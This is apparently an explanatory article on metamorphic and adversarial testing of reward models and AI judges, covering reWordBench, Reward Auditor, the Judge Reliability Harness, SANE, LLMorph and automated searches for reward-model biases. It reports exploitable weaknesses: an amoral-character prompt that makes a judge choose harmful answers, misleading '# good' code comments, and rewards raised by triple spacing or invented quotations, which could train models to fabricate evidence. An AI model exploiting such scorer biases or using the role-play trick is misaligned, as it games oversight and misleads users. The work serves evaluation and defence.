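In eleven months the researchers filed 195 bug reports on GCC and LLVM. By March 2014 developers had confirmed 147 distinct bugs and fixed 110 of them. Of the 147, 95 produced wrong code, 33 crashed the compiler, and 19 made it hang or run very slowly. None of the original programs had exposed a bug. Most of those programs came from Csmith, which other researchers had used to test these compilers for years. Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code, partly because deleting statements that never run cannot introduce undefined behaviour. The group's slides, *emi testing*, list two later tools, Athena, which also inserts code that never runs, and Hermes, which changes code that does run.

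Orion's guarantee doesn't apply to text. A tester can see which lines a program skipped, but any word in an answer might affect its quality.

### Moved scores and flipped preferences

In this example, the prompt is "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" The correct answer, A, is "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the Earth." The wrong answer, B, is "The Moon does not turn on its axis." The tester rewords A as "One trip round the Earth takes the Moon as long as one turn on its axis", and then as "The Moon spins exactly once each time it circles the Earth." In the last row of the table, the tester rewords both answers. The scores in the table are invented.

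| Version | Score of A | Score of B | Margin | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 1.8 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 0.77 |
| First rewording of A | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| Second rewording of A | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Both answers reworded | 1.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 | 0.77 |

The first rewording lowers A's score by 0.8, but A still ranks first. The second lowers it by 1.5, more than the original margin, so the preference flips. When both scores fall by 0.8, the preference is as strong as before.

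A flip is clearer evidence of an error than a change in score, but whether one occurs depends partly on the margin between the two scores. If B had scored −2, neither rewording would have caused a flip, although A's score would have moved just as far. Such movement can still do harm. A third answer that scored 1.4 would rank below the original A but above the first rewording, so a developer who uses the model to pick the best of several answers might get a different one just because A was reworded.

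### Twenty-eight ways to change a preference pair

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to pairs from *RewardBench*. It focuses on rankings rather than scores because few rewrites leave an answer exactly as good as it was. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer might reasonably lower its score a little, but if both answers have them, the ranking should stay the same.

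Some transformations use fixed templates to add quotation marks, a random web address or an empty phrase such as "and true is true". Others imitate the variation found in ordinary use, with typos, machine-written paraphrases, or text converted to speech and back. A last group targets code, mathematics and safety.

The researchers tested ten leading reward models from the *RewardBench* rankings of December 2024. Seven give each answer a score, and three are language models that choose between two answers. The table shows, for four of the ten models, the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after a transformation, where guessing would get 50%.

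| Transformation | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Swapped answer formats (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
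| "# bad" after every line of both answers (code) | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" in the right answer, "# good" in the wrong one (code) | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

In *RewardBench*'s math pairs, the right answer always gives its result in a box, and the wrong answer always gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the scores of right answers tended to fall and those of wrong answers to rise, so the models had apparently learned to reward the box. On safety pairs, a prompt that told the model to play an amoral character cut the accuracy of another 70-billion-parameter judge from 91% to 8%, meaning it nearly always chose the harmful answer over the refusal.

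Changes in accuracy can understate how many rankings flipped, because a flip from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong. QRM-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers added empty phrases to the prompt and both answers, so those phrases reversed the model's ranking of at least 12% of the pairs.

### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce this sensitivity in training. For a prompt x, an answer y with rating s, and a paraphrase y′ of the answer, their reward model r minimises

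(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term penalises distance from the rating, and the second penalises any gap between the two scores. The researchers set α to 10, so a gap of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the penalty. The table compares this training with ordinary training, again showing accuracy before and after the transformations.

| Category | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
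| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The new model's accuracy falls less in every category, including on transformations that the training did not use. On hard chat, the fall shrinks from 16.6 points to 8.7, which the paper describes as roughly halving it. But more than half of that improvement comes from the new model being 4.2 points less accurate on the original pairs, and the rest from it being 3.6 points more accurate on the transformed ones. On safety, the new model is less accurate on both the original and the transformed pairs.

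The researchers also used each reward model to guide a language model. Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, preferred the outputs guided by the new reward model up to 59% of the time. Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, so a bias toward its own style of wording may have influenced the result.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing could still reverse the preferences of two newer reward models, both from Skywork V2, and tried to repair them by adjusting their internal activations. On pairs about harmlessness, the repair that worked best on paraphrases restored only 29.5% of the reversed preferences in one model and 44% in the other. It also reversed 14% and 23% of the preferences that had been right before any rewriting. On factual questions, another repair restored 52% and 59% of the reversed preferences without damaging the original ones.

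### Deciding whether a weakness is systematic

A tester who tries enough rewrites will find a few that flip a preference in almost any model. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a whole class of changes weakens a model's preferences by more than chance would explain. They call a model suitable if it stays reliable under a stated perturbation, such as typos in the prompt, so a model may be suitable under one perturbation but not another.

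They use pairs with a known right answer. For each pair, they calculate the Bradley-Terry probability the model assigns to the right answer before and after the change, and subtract the second from the first. The first rewording in the Moon example gives 0.77 − 0.60, or 0.17. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference in probability would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore reverses signs at random many times and counts how often this gives a result at least as large as the observed one.

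Suppose the differences on eight pairs are 0.17, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and −0.02. Their mean is 0.075 and their standard deviation is 0.058, so the effect size is about 1.3. Of the 256 ways to assign the signs, only two give a mean of at least 0.075: the real assignment and the one with every sign positive. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008.

Zang and colleagues preferred this test to the usual t-test because the differences often did not follow a normal distribution. They count a weakness as systematic only if the p-value is below a threshold and the effect size exceeds a margin the tester considers tolerable. Testing many perturbations would produce some false findings by chance, so they also adjust the thresholds to limit the expected share of findings that are false.

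One study applied ten perturbations to 26 reward models. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant username, and five changed the answers, for example by substituting synonyms, translating them or adding headings and lists. On the chat questions of RM-Bench, translation significantly weakened the preferences of 22 models, and substituting synonyms did so for 20. The paper reports that 21 models failed under both prompt and answer changes, but its table marks significant weaknesses of both kinds for only 15. Another seven failed only when the answers changed, and four had no significant weakness. Weaknesses were less common in mathematics and code than in chat and safety.

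The researchers also tested whether these weaknesses matter in training. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high. With each one, they trained one language model on ordinary material and another on material containing the perturbations, and GPT-4o compared the two. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often the second language model won (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how often it won (−0.26). This is a good reason to measure score changes as well as flips. But ten reward models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the range tends to inflate a correlation.

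### A reward model that is consistently wrong

Two of the four models without a significant weakness are versions of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. But Wu and colleagues found that the later version lost 15 points of accuracy on paraphrases and 17 on typos. The two studies may differ because they used different pairs and changed different parts of them. The later version may also have had less confidence in right answers to lose than a more accurate model, since it does worse than guessing on RM-Bench's hard questions.

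A reward model that always scores B, the claim that the Moon does not turn, two points above A, however the tester words either answer, passes every invariance test because neither its preference nor its margin changes. A model that gave all answers the same score would also pass, and the paraphrase term in Wu and colleagues' formula would not penalize it. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement-learning systems, calls metamorphic relations necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

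Labels remain useful. Cho and colleagues found that checking against labels exposed more faults in language models than metamorphic relations did, but the relations identified 11% of the failures that labelled tests missed. A labelled test checks only the original wording, so it cannot catch a model that fails on a paraphrase.

Relations that require the score to change can catch some consistent errors. If the tester replaces "once" with "twice" in answer A, the answer's score should fall. A reward model that ignores facts altogether will fail this test, but one that has learned the wrong fact about the Moon could still pass.

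### Rewrites that change the quality of an answer

A reward model can also fail an invariance test without making an error. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, converting the answer "Dolphin and shark" to speech and back turns it into "Dolphin in Shark", while the longer, rejected answer ends up with only one animal's name misspelt. A model that now prefers the longer answer may well be right. The researchers acknowledge that they could not strictly guarantee that their machine-written paraphrases kept the meaning, and that they relied on small manual checks.

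A paraphrase can change an answer's tone while keeping its advice. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The preferred answer gently suggests that they may be drinking to cope with stress, and recommends breathing exercises. The paraphrase gives the same advice but begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding", so a person might reasonably rate it lower. The same paper adds a warning to right answers that they may be harmful or misleading, and a note to wrong answers that they are helpful and safe. It treats the substance as unchanged, but a false warning makes a right answer worse, even if it is still better than the wrong one.

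Translation raises a different problem for tests based on confidence. If a user cannot read the new language, both answers become nearly useless and differ less in quality. A reward model should then be less confident about which is better, but Zang and colleagues count this drop in confidence as a weakness. A flipped preference is stronger evidence of an error, because making both answers equally hard to read gives no reason to prefer the one that was worse.

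## Generating tests for AI judges automatically

The researchers who tested reward models by rewriting answers chose each kind of rewrite themselves and decided how it should affect the score. That becomes laborious with AI judges, because a developer can create a new one just by writing a new criterion, such as "rate how concise this summary is". Two systems from 2026 generate tests for such judges with much less human work. The Judge Reliability Harness, from the research organisation RAND, uses the same fixed list of tests for every judge, while SANE uses an AI agent to devise new tests from each judge's criterion.

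### A fixed list of tests

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, start with answers that already have a label or score. One language model rewrites them, another checks the result, and a person can accept, edit or reject each test before the judge sees it. The list contains these tests:

- **Label flip:** the rewritten answer clearly breaks the judge's criteria, so the verdict should change.
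- **Layout:** the words stay the same, but the rewrite adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. The score should not change.
- **Paraphrase:** the wording changes but the meaning does not, so the score should stay the same.
- **Length:** the rewrite is longer or shorter with the same facts, and again the score should not change.
- **Repetition:** the judge scores identical copies of an answer.
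- **Graded answers:** a model writes new answers to deserve each score on the judge's scale.

For judges that assess AI agents, the harness edits the record of an agent's actions so that it breaks or satisfies the criteria.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain requests for dangerous or harmful material, AgentHarm contains harmful multi-step tasks, and PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected verdict, averaged over the tests.

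| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 62.3% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69.4% | 60.5% | 37.3% | 81.3% |

Llama, the cheapest of the four, ranked first or close to first on every benchmark. But the researchers used only ten original answers from each of the first three benchmarks. A judge that passes six of ten tests could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11 of 16 inserted violations, three fewer than each of the other judges.

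Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout harm judges more than changes of wording. The averages for each test, across all four judges, give this only limited support:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
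| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | – |

On PERSUADE, the judges did slightly worse on identical copies than on essays with a changed layout, so layout can't explain the low pass rates. A more likely explanation is that the harness compares the judge's score with the expected score, not with the judge's score for the original. Suppose an essay's label is 4 and a judge gives it 5 both before and after someone adds blank lines. The judge is consistent but fails the test. However, the paper also describes the repetition test as comparing a judge's scores with each other. If so, the judges' scores on PERSUADE varied too much to attribute the failures to layout. Layout may well matter on HarmBench, where the pass rate for changed layouts is about 13 points lower than for identical copies.

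The label-flip result on FORTRESS is more worrying, since the judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the answers that a model had rewritten to break the criteria. Either the judges have a serious weakness or some of the rewritten answers didn't break the criteria. The reviewers accepted all the rewrites for this benchmark without edits. On AgentHarm, though, they had to edit 14 of the 16 records meant to contain a violation, but only two of the 16 meant to satisfy the criteria. The researchers mainly blame safety guardrails in GPT-4o, which they used to write the violations.

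An earlier test collection relied much more on people. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) designed 22 kinds of change by hand, had GPT-4 Turbo generate 2,400 altered answers, and had students check them. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes made a different change from the one requested, or explained an error but then left it out of the answer.

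Their results also show why a judge needs both tests that expect the same score and tests that expect a lower one, since an insensitive judge can do well on the first kind and a harsh judge on the second. With a detailed scoring guide, GPT-4 Turbo kept its score for 96% of harmless rewrites, but also for 73% of factual answers into which the researchers had put an error. With a simpler request, the figures were 71% and 54%. Llama-3-70B was too harsh when it received a correct answer for comparison. It gave full marks to only 1% of the factual answers with errors, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewrites.

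### Why one relation cannot serve every judge

Suppose a summary of a council meeting reads "The council approved the budget", and a tester adds "It voted 7 to 2 after a two-hour debate." The right change in the score depends on what the judge measures:

| Judge's criterion | Expected change in score |
|---|---|
| Concision | Lower |
| Coverage of the main points | Higher, if the vote is an important point |
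| Faithfulness to the source | None, if the source reports the vote and the debate |
| Toxicity | None |

A fixed test that expects a judge's score to stay the same when a response's length changes would wrongly fail a good concision judge. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) contrast concision with coverage to argue that a test generator has to take the judge's criterion into account. They make the same point about formatting, which may be irrelevant to faithfulness but matter for professionalism.

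SANE starts from six general requirements for a judge, including repeatability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a text with more of the measured quality should not score lower. An agent reads the judge's criterion, its implementation and some sample texts, then lists the abilities that this judge needs. For each ability, the agent writes metamorphic relations and generates test cases. A relation and its cases form a test family.

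For a toxicity judge, the agent decided that one necessary ability was recognising insults without swear words. It took a neutral sentence about energy audits in a city district and added a sentence comparing the residents' association to "a daycare room". The addition also advises sending the association material in very large print, with pictures. The relation is

s_aug ≥ s_base − ε

where s_base is the toxicity score of the original text, s_aug is the score with the insult added, and ε is a tolerance for random variation in the judge's scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05 and the original scores 0.10. A score of 0.60 for the insulting version passes. So does 0.07, because the fall is small enough to be noise, while 0.02 fails.

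A score of 0.10 also passes, so a judge that fails to detect the insult satisfies this relation. To catch such a judge, a tester would have to require the score to rise by some minimum amount, which could cause false alarms if the added insult is mild. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes this as a general trade-off in which weak relations miss failures and strong ones raise false alarms.

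The survey also warns that automatic generation may replace the work of inventing relations with that of checking them. In an early trial it covers, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems, and many were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed some correct relations that human testers had overlooked, and others that were plausible but incorrect.

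### Three conditions for a valid test

Ludwick and Hsiao count a generated test as valid only if it meets three conditions:

1. The relation fits the criterion (A). A test that expects added detail to raise a concision score breaks this condition.
2. The text makes the intended change (Z). If the agent asks for an insult and the model writes a polite complaint, the relation may be sound but the case is useless.
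3. The relation applies to this case (I). Deleting a sentence from a summary should usually lower its coverage score, but not if the sentence only repeats an earlier one.

The probability that a generated case is valid is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the case has met the earlier conditions:

P(valid) = P(A) × P(Z given A) × P(I given A and Z)

Ludwick and Hsiao measured these probabilities for both systems, using judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both from the same 1,200 examples, and nobody edited or removed any. The product is 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987, or about 0.57, for SANE and 0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986, or about 0.61, for the harness.

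If each candidate relation had produced ten cases, the cases would have dropped out roughly as follows:

| Cases remaining | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| All potential cases | 1,330 | 350 |
| Relation fits the criterion | 1,080 | 250 |
| Text also makes the intended change | 765 | 215 |
| Relation also applies to the case | 755 | 212 |

SANE's relations fitted the criteria more often, as expected of relations written for each judge. But the model applied them correctly less often, perhaps because inserting a veiled insult is harder than adding blank lines. These differences nearly cancel out, so about four in ten potential cases are invalid under either system.

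### More relations, or better ones?

In their main comparison, Ludwick and Hsiao count test families. They call a family validated if at least six of its ten sampled cases are valid. They call it fault-finding if the judge breaks the relation in at least one valid case, or breaks a relation defined across the whole family.

| Stage | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate relations | 133 | 35 |
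| Relations that fit the criterion | 108 | 25 |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Fault-finding families | 31 | 10 |

The harness has 35 candidates because it applied the same seven relations to five judges. About 58% of SANE's candidates and 60% of the harness's became validated families, so SANE's advantage comes from starting with more candidates. Among validated families, 48% of the harness's found a fault, compared with 40% of SANE's. On coherence, three of the harness's four validated families found a fault, compared with four of SANE's eleven.

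But the harness found no faults in the professionalism and toxicity judges, while SANE found faults in all five judges. This counts in SANE's favour, because there were probably faults to find. The professionalism judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings of politeness, which is one part of professionalism.

SANE's lead also depends on how strictly one defines a validated family. When Ludwick and Hsiao required all ten cases to be valid, SANE had 22 validated families and the harness 14. Only eight of SANE's families and seven of the harness's found a fault.

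If one broken relation is enough to count a family as finding a fault, rare mistakes can inflate the count. For a family with ten valid cases, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is also the share of SANE's families that found a fault. Those 31 families didn't necessarily all raise false alarms, but requiring two or three broken cases per family would give a more reliable count.

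Ludwick and Hsiao used GPT-5.2 rather than people to decide which tests were valid. They asked the model three times for each decision and took the majority answer, which removes occasional errors but not those the model makes consistently. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human checks would provide an independent estimate of the model's errors.

Models sometimes do this kind of checking well. For *FaithformBench* (2026), which contains mathematical reasoning with errors inserted, three models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked. The models disagreed with human checkers in nine cases and were stricter in seven of them. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model and human experts agreed 94% of the time on whether a rewritten question kept its meaning. But the vast majority of the rewrites did keep their meaning, so a model that always answered "yes" would also have agreed with the experts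 most of the time. Neither result shows how well GPT-5.2 recognises a valid test of professionalism.

### Ranking judges by their test results

Ludwick and Hsiao also checked their faithfulness tests against human labels. They ranked 11 models by how often each passed the generated tests, then ranked them again by AUROC on FaithBench, a collection of summaries that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one.

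SANE's ranking of judges had a correlation of 0.852 with the ranking based on FaithBench's human labels, while the harness's ranking had a correlation of 0.100 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship). Judges that did well on SANE's tests also tended to do well on real summaries. These correlations are better evidence than the number of fault-finding families, because people, not GPT-5.2, labelled FaithBench.

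The gap between the systems is uncertain because, with only 11 models, the harness's true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.7. SANE also had 165 valid faithfulness cases and the harness only 55, so chance affected the harness's pass rates more. Most models passed nearly the same share of the harness's tests, so small changes in those rates could easily change their order. Ludwick and Hsiao could have tested whether the smaller number of cases explains the gap by repeatedly drawing 55 of SANE's cases and recalculating the correlation. They compared the rankings only for faithfulness, so SANE's tests may be less informative about other criteria.

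### How often a broken relation is a real error

People have checked the output of LLMorph, the tool that Cho and colleagues used for their tests of language models, which applies 36 fixed metamorphic relations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example. A text says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks what features glaciers form. The text doesn't answer the question, so the correct response is "unknown", which GPT-4o gave at first. After LLMorph added some random spaces, GPT-4o answered "cirque", so the tool had found a real error.

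About 62% of the failures that the researchers inspected were real errors like this one, but the share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the task and the relation. Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. In one, a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which may have made the question unreadable. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. For example, a model was flagged for calling Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one run and his "successor" in the other, although both are correct.

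Repeating the tests does not remove the false alarms caused by faulty rewrites. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the inspected cases, 46% of these false alarms failed in all ten runs, but only 21% of the real errors did. Keeping only the tests that failed every time would therefore discard most of the real errors.

Automatic test generators were already producing false alarms before current language models. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, asked people to check tests from four earlier generators and found that 44% were false alarms. One generator had changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a film review but kept the expected verdict negative. Another had replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about an iPhone battery.

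Huang and colleagues built a filter for such cases. It compares the meaning of the words around each change as well as the meaning of the whole sentence, because one wrong word hardly affects the similarity of two long sentences. The filter separated good tests from bad ones better than existing measures did, but its average precision was only 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

### What false alarms do to a count of faults

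If 62% of LLMorph's 99,099 failed tests were real errors, there would be about 61,400 real errors and 37,700 false alarms. This estimate could be well off because the researchers inspected three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many failures it had produced.

Suppose one relation produces 900 failures, of which 30% are real, and another produces 100, all of them real. A tester who inspects the same number from each would estimate that 65% of all the failures are real, but the true figure is 37% (370 out of 1,000). To correct a total, a tester should inspect a random sample of all the failures or calculate a separate rate for each relation. If 62 of 100 randomly chosen failures are real, the true share is probably between about 52% and 72%.

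The same correction could apply to the comparison of SANE with the harness. At LLMorph's rate, SANE's 31 fault-finding families would fall to about 19 and the harness's ten to about six. SANE filters out tests that it classifies as invalid, so its rate may be better, but nobody has measured it. If the two systems have different rates, the correction would also change the ratio of SANE's count to the harness's.

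False alarms also distort comparisons between judges. Suppose judge A fails 100 tests and judge B fails 80, but 38 of the tests that both fail are invalid. A then has 62 real errors and B has 42, so A makes 48% more errors than B, rather than the 25% more in the raw counts.

Invalid tests become a bigger problem as judges improve, because a better judge makes fewer real errors but still fails many invalid tests. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise flaws inserted into machine-learning research, provides some evidence. Human reviewers confirmed 82 of 88 test items that at least two of the three strongest models got right, but a much smaller share of the items that most of these models got wrong.

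The table shows the effect for 1,000 generated tests, of which 50 are invalid. It assumes that every judge fails all 50.

| Judge's error rate on valid tests | Real errors | False alarms | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 79% |
| 5% | 48 | 50 | 49% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 28% |

All three rows use the same tests, so a developer cannot use a false-alarm rate measured on one judge to correct the results of a much better or worse one. A developer who reuses generated tests on a new judge needs to inspect a new sample of that judge's failures.

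## Searching for errors instead of waiting for them

Comparing reward models on a fixed set of preference pairs, or rewriting answers from a list of changes, finds only the errors that those tests trigger. Well-chosen tests do find many errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) still distorted the scores, despite years of work on these problems. But someone has to suspect a weakness before testing for it. A search uses the scorer's outputs on earlier inputs to choose the next ones, so it can reach errors that nobody suspected.

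Searching for disagreements between reward models can be more useful than waiting for them to appear in ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores high and a second scores low. They compared the gap between the two scores with the rating of a stronger reward model, which stood in for the truth. The gap was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but for answers from the search, a larger gap usually meant a worse answer (−0.70). Small disagreements between similar reward models are mostly noise, and ordinary answers seldom cause large ones.

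Bukharin and colleagues marked about 1,000 of the answers they found as rejected, added them to the training data, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, their search no longer succeeded. The search had produced many bad answers, but no description of what was wrong with them.

### Testing a description instead of an answer

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for the descriptions themselves. They call a description such as "triple spaces between words" an attribute. To test one, they take answers to many prompts and have a language model rewrite each answer so that it has the attribute but otherwise changes as little as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one. This gives two numbers for an attribute A:

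R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

The attribute is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favors it and the judge does not.

An invented example uses the attribute "ends with a proverb" and four answers. Adding a proverb changes the reward by +1.5, +0.8, −0.3 and +1.2, so the average, R, is 0.8. The judge prefers the original in three pairs and calls the other a tie, so J is 0.125. The attribute counts as a bias, although the reward model and the judge may have agreed on the third answer.

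This is differential testing with a hypothesis as the input. Both scorers assess the same claim about what makes an answer better, and if they reach opposite verdicts, the method flags the claim for a person to examine. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of a single odd one. A flagged hypothesis describes a class of failures, whereas the discrepancy competition between reward models returned single preference pairs that someone still had to interpret. The rewriting comes from metamorphic testing, except that the judge decides which way the score should move instead of the tester. Wang and colleagues point out that the method works for any two scorers, even if neither is better.

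### How the search improves its guesses

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as requests for help with Python or opinions on politics, and had language models write prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because the same feature of an answer can affect the reward differently from topic to topic. In a preliminary check, turning an answer into a list changed the reward by 0.02 on average across a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

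For each topic, six open models wrote answers and the reward model scored them. A second language model then looked for features that distinguished the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. The researchers reversed the scores shown to this second model, so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst, which encouraged it to look for faults in them. They also did not tell it that the goal was to find biases in a reward model, because it might then have listed the well-known ones.

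The search started from up to 64 attributes per topic and ran for five rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. Measure R and J for every attribute on a new sample of prompts.
2. Discard many of those with the lowest R or the highest J, then keep the ones closest to the Pareto frontier. An attribute is on this frontier if no other attribute beats it on one measure without being worse on the other.
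3. Ask a language model for four variations of each survivor.

The researchers tested the final candidates on new prompts, using rewriting models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They then removed duplicates and any attributes they thought people would not mind.

### Extra spaces and invented quotations

The reward model under test was Skywork-V2-8B, which led *RewardBench 2* at the time but came last in the discrepancy competition. The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics. Ten of the 17 had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts. To pass, a candidate had to show the effect with at least two of the three rewriting models, so that a quirk of one rewriter could not produce a positive result.

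The oddest of the ten was triple spacing. On questions about politics, putting three spaces between words raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the spaced version only 2% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1.2-point difference predicts a 77% chance that a person would prefer the version with the extra spaces.

The table shows how the search arrived at this attribute. The figures come from the small samples used during the search.

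| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. They apparently survived because the judge penalized them so heavily, which kept them near the frontier. This line of attributes began with a typo in one sampled answer, and none of the original answers checked for triple spaces had any.

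Wang and colleagues then tried triple spacing on all 20 topics. It raised the reward by 2.37 points for replies to people who believed a conspiracy theory, but lowered it by 2.20 for Python answers and by 3.68 for workplace emails. The average change across all 20 topics was only about +0.07. A tester who looked only at that average would have concluded that spacing hardly matters, but counting large changes in either direction would have exposed the problem.

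The more serious finding is that, for questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one published example, the original answer says that it cannot provide information about a newspaper's corrections. The rewritten answer adds a denial from the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they wrote a new attribute by hand to test the effect of specific but false details about the fictitious event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 15.6% of pairs. A language model trained on such scores could learn to invent evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

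Some of the other biases are less certain. In replies about conspiracy theories, the reward rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points when the answer suggested that a distressed user speak to a mental health professional. Two of the three published examples start from a refusal that says little more than "I can't help with that." Adding almost any sensible sentence to such a short answer might raise its score. Adding a different sentence of the same length as a control would show whether the increase is specific to this advice. Triple spacing doesn't have this problem, because the words stay the same.

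It is also debatable whether such advice makes the answer worse. The judge rated the answer worse in most cases, but a reader might find the advice kind.

*BiasScope* (2026) uses a similar automated search to find biases in AI judges. It also modifies an existing benchmark to expose such biases, and even strong judges have error rates above 50% on this harder version.

### Several rounds or one long list?

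A simpler method would be to propose a long list of attributes once and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared this single-round search with two multi-round searches, one with five rounds and four variations per survivor, and the other with three rounds and eight variations per survivor. All three tested 320 attributes per topic.

They scored each version by adding up the reward effects of the biases it found, with a discount for similarity. A bias's effect counts in full if the bias is unlike every stronger one on the list, and hardly at all if the bias nearly repeats one. Suppose a search finds two biases with effects of 2.0 and 1.5. If their descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. If the similarity is 0.2, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.2.

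The five-round search did best overall and the single-round search did worst. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation, so they say firm conclusions would need more runs. The longer searches also retested the surviving attributes on new prompts every round. The single-round search had to choose ten attributes out of 320 from one sample of 32 prompts, which makes it easy to pick attributes that scored well by chance. Some of the advantage may therefore come from repeated measurement rather than better ideas.

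### Planting biases to see what the search misses

No list of discovered biases can show how many remain. Software testers sometimes estimate this by inserting known faults and counting how many their tests find. Wang and colleagues did the same with three artificial biases, which favoured answers that begin with a phrase such as "Sure", answers with section headers and answers with lists.

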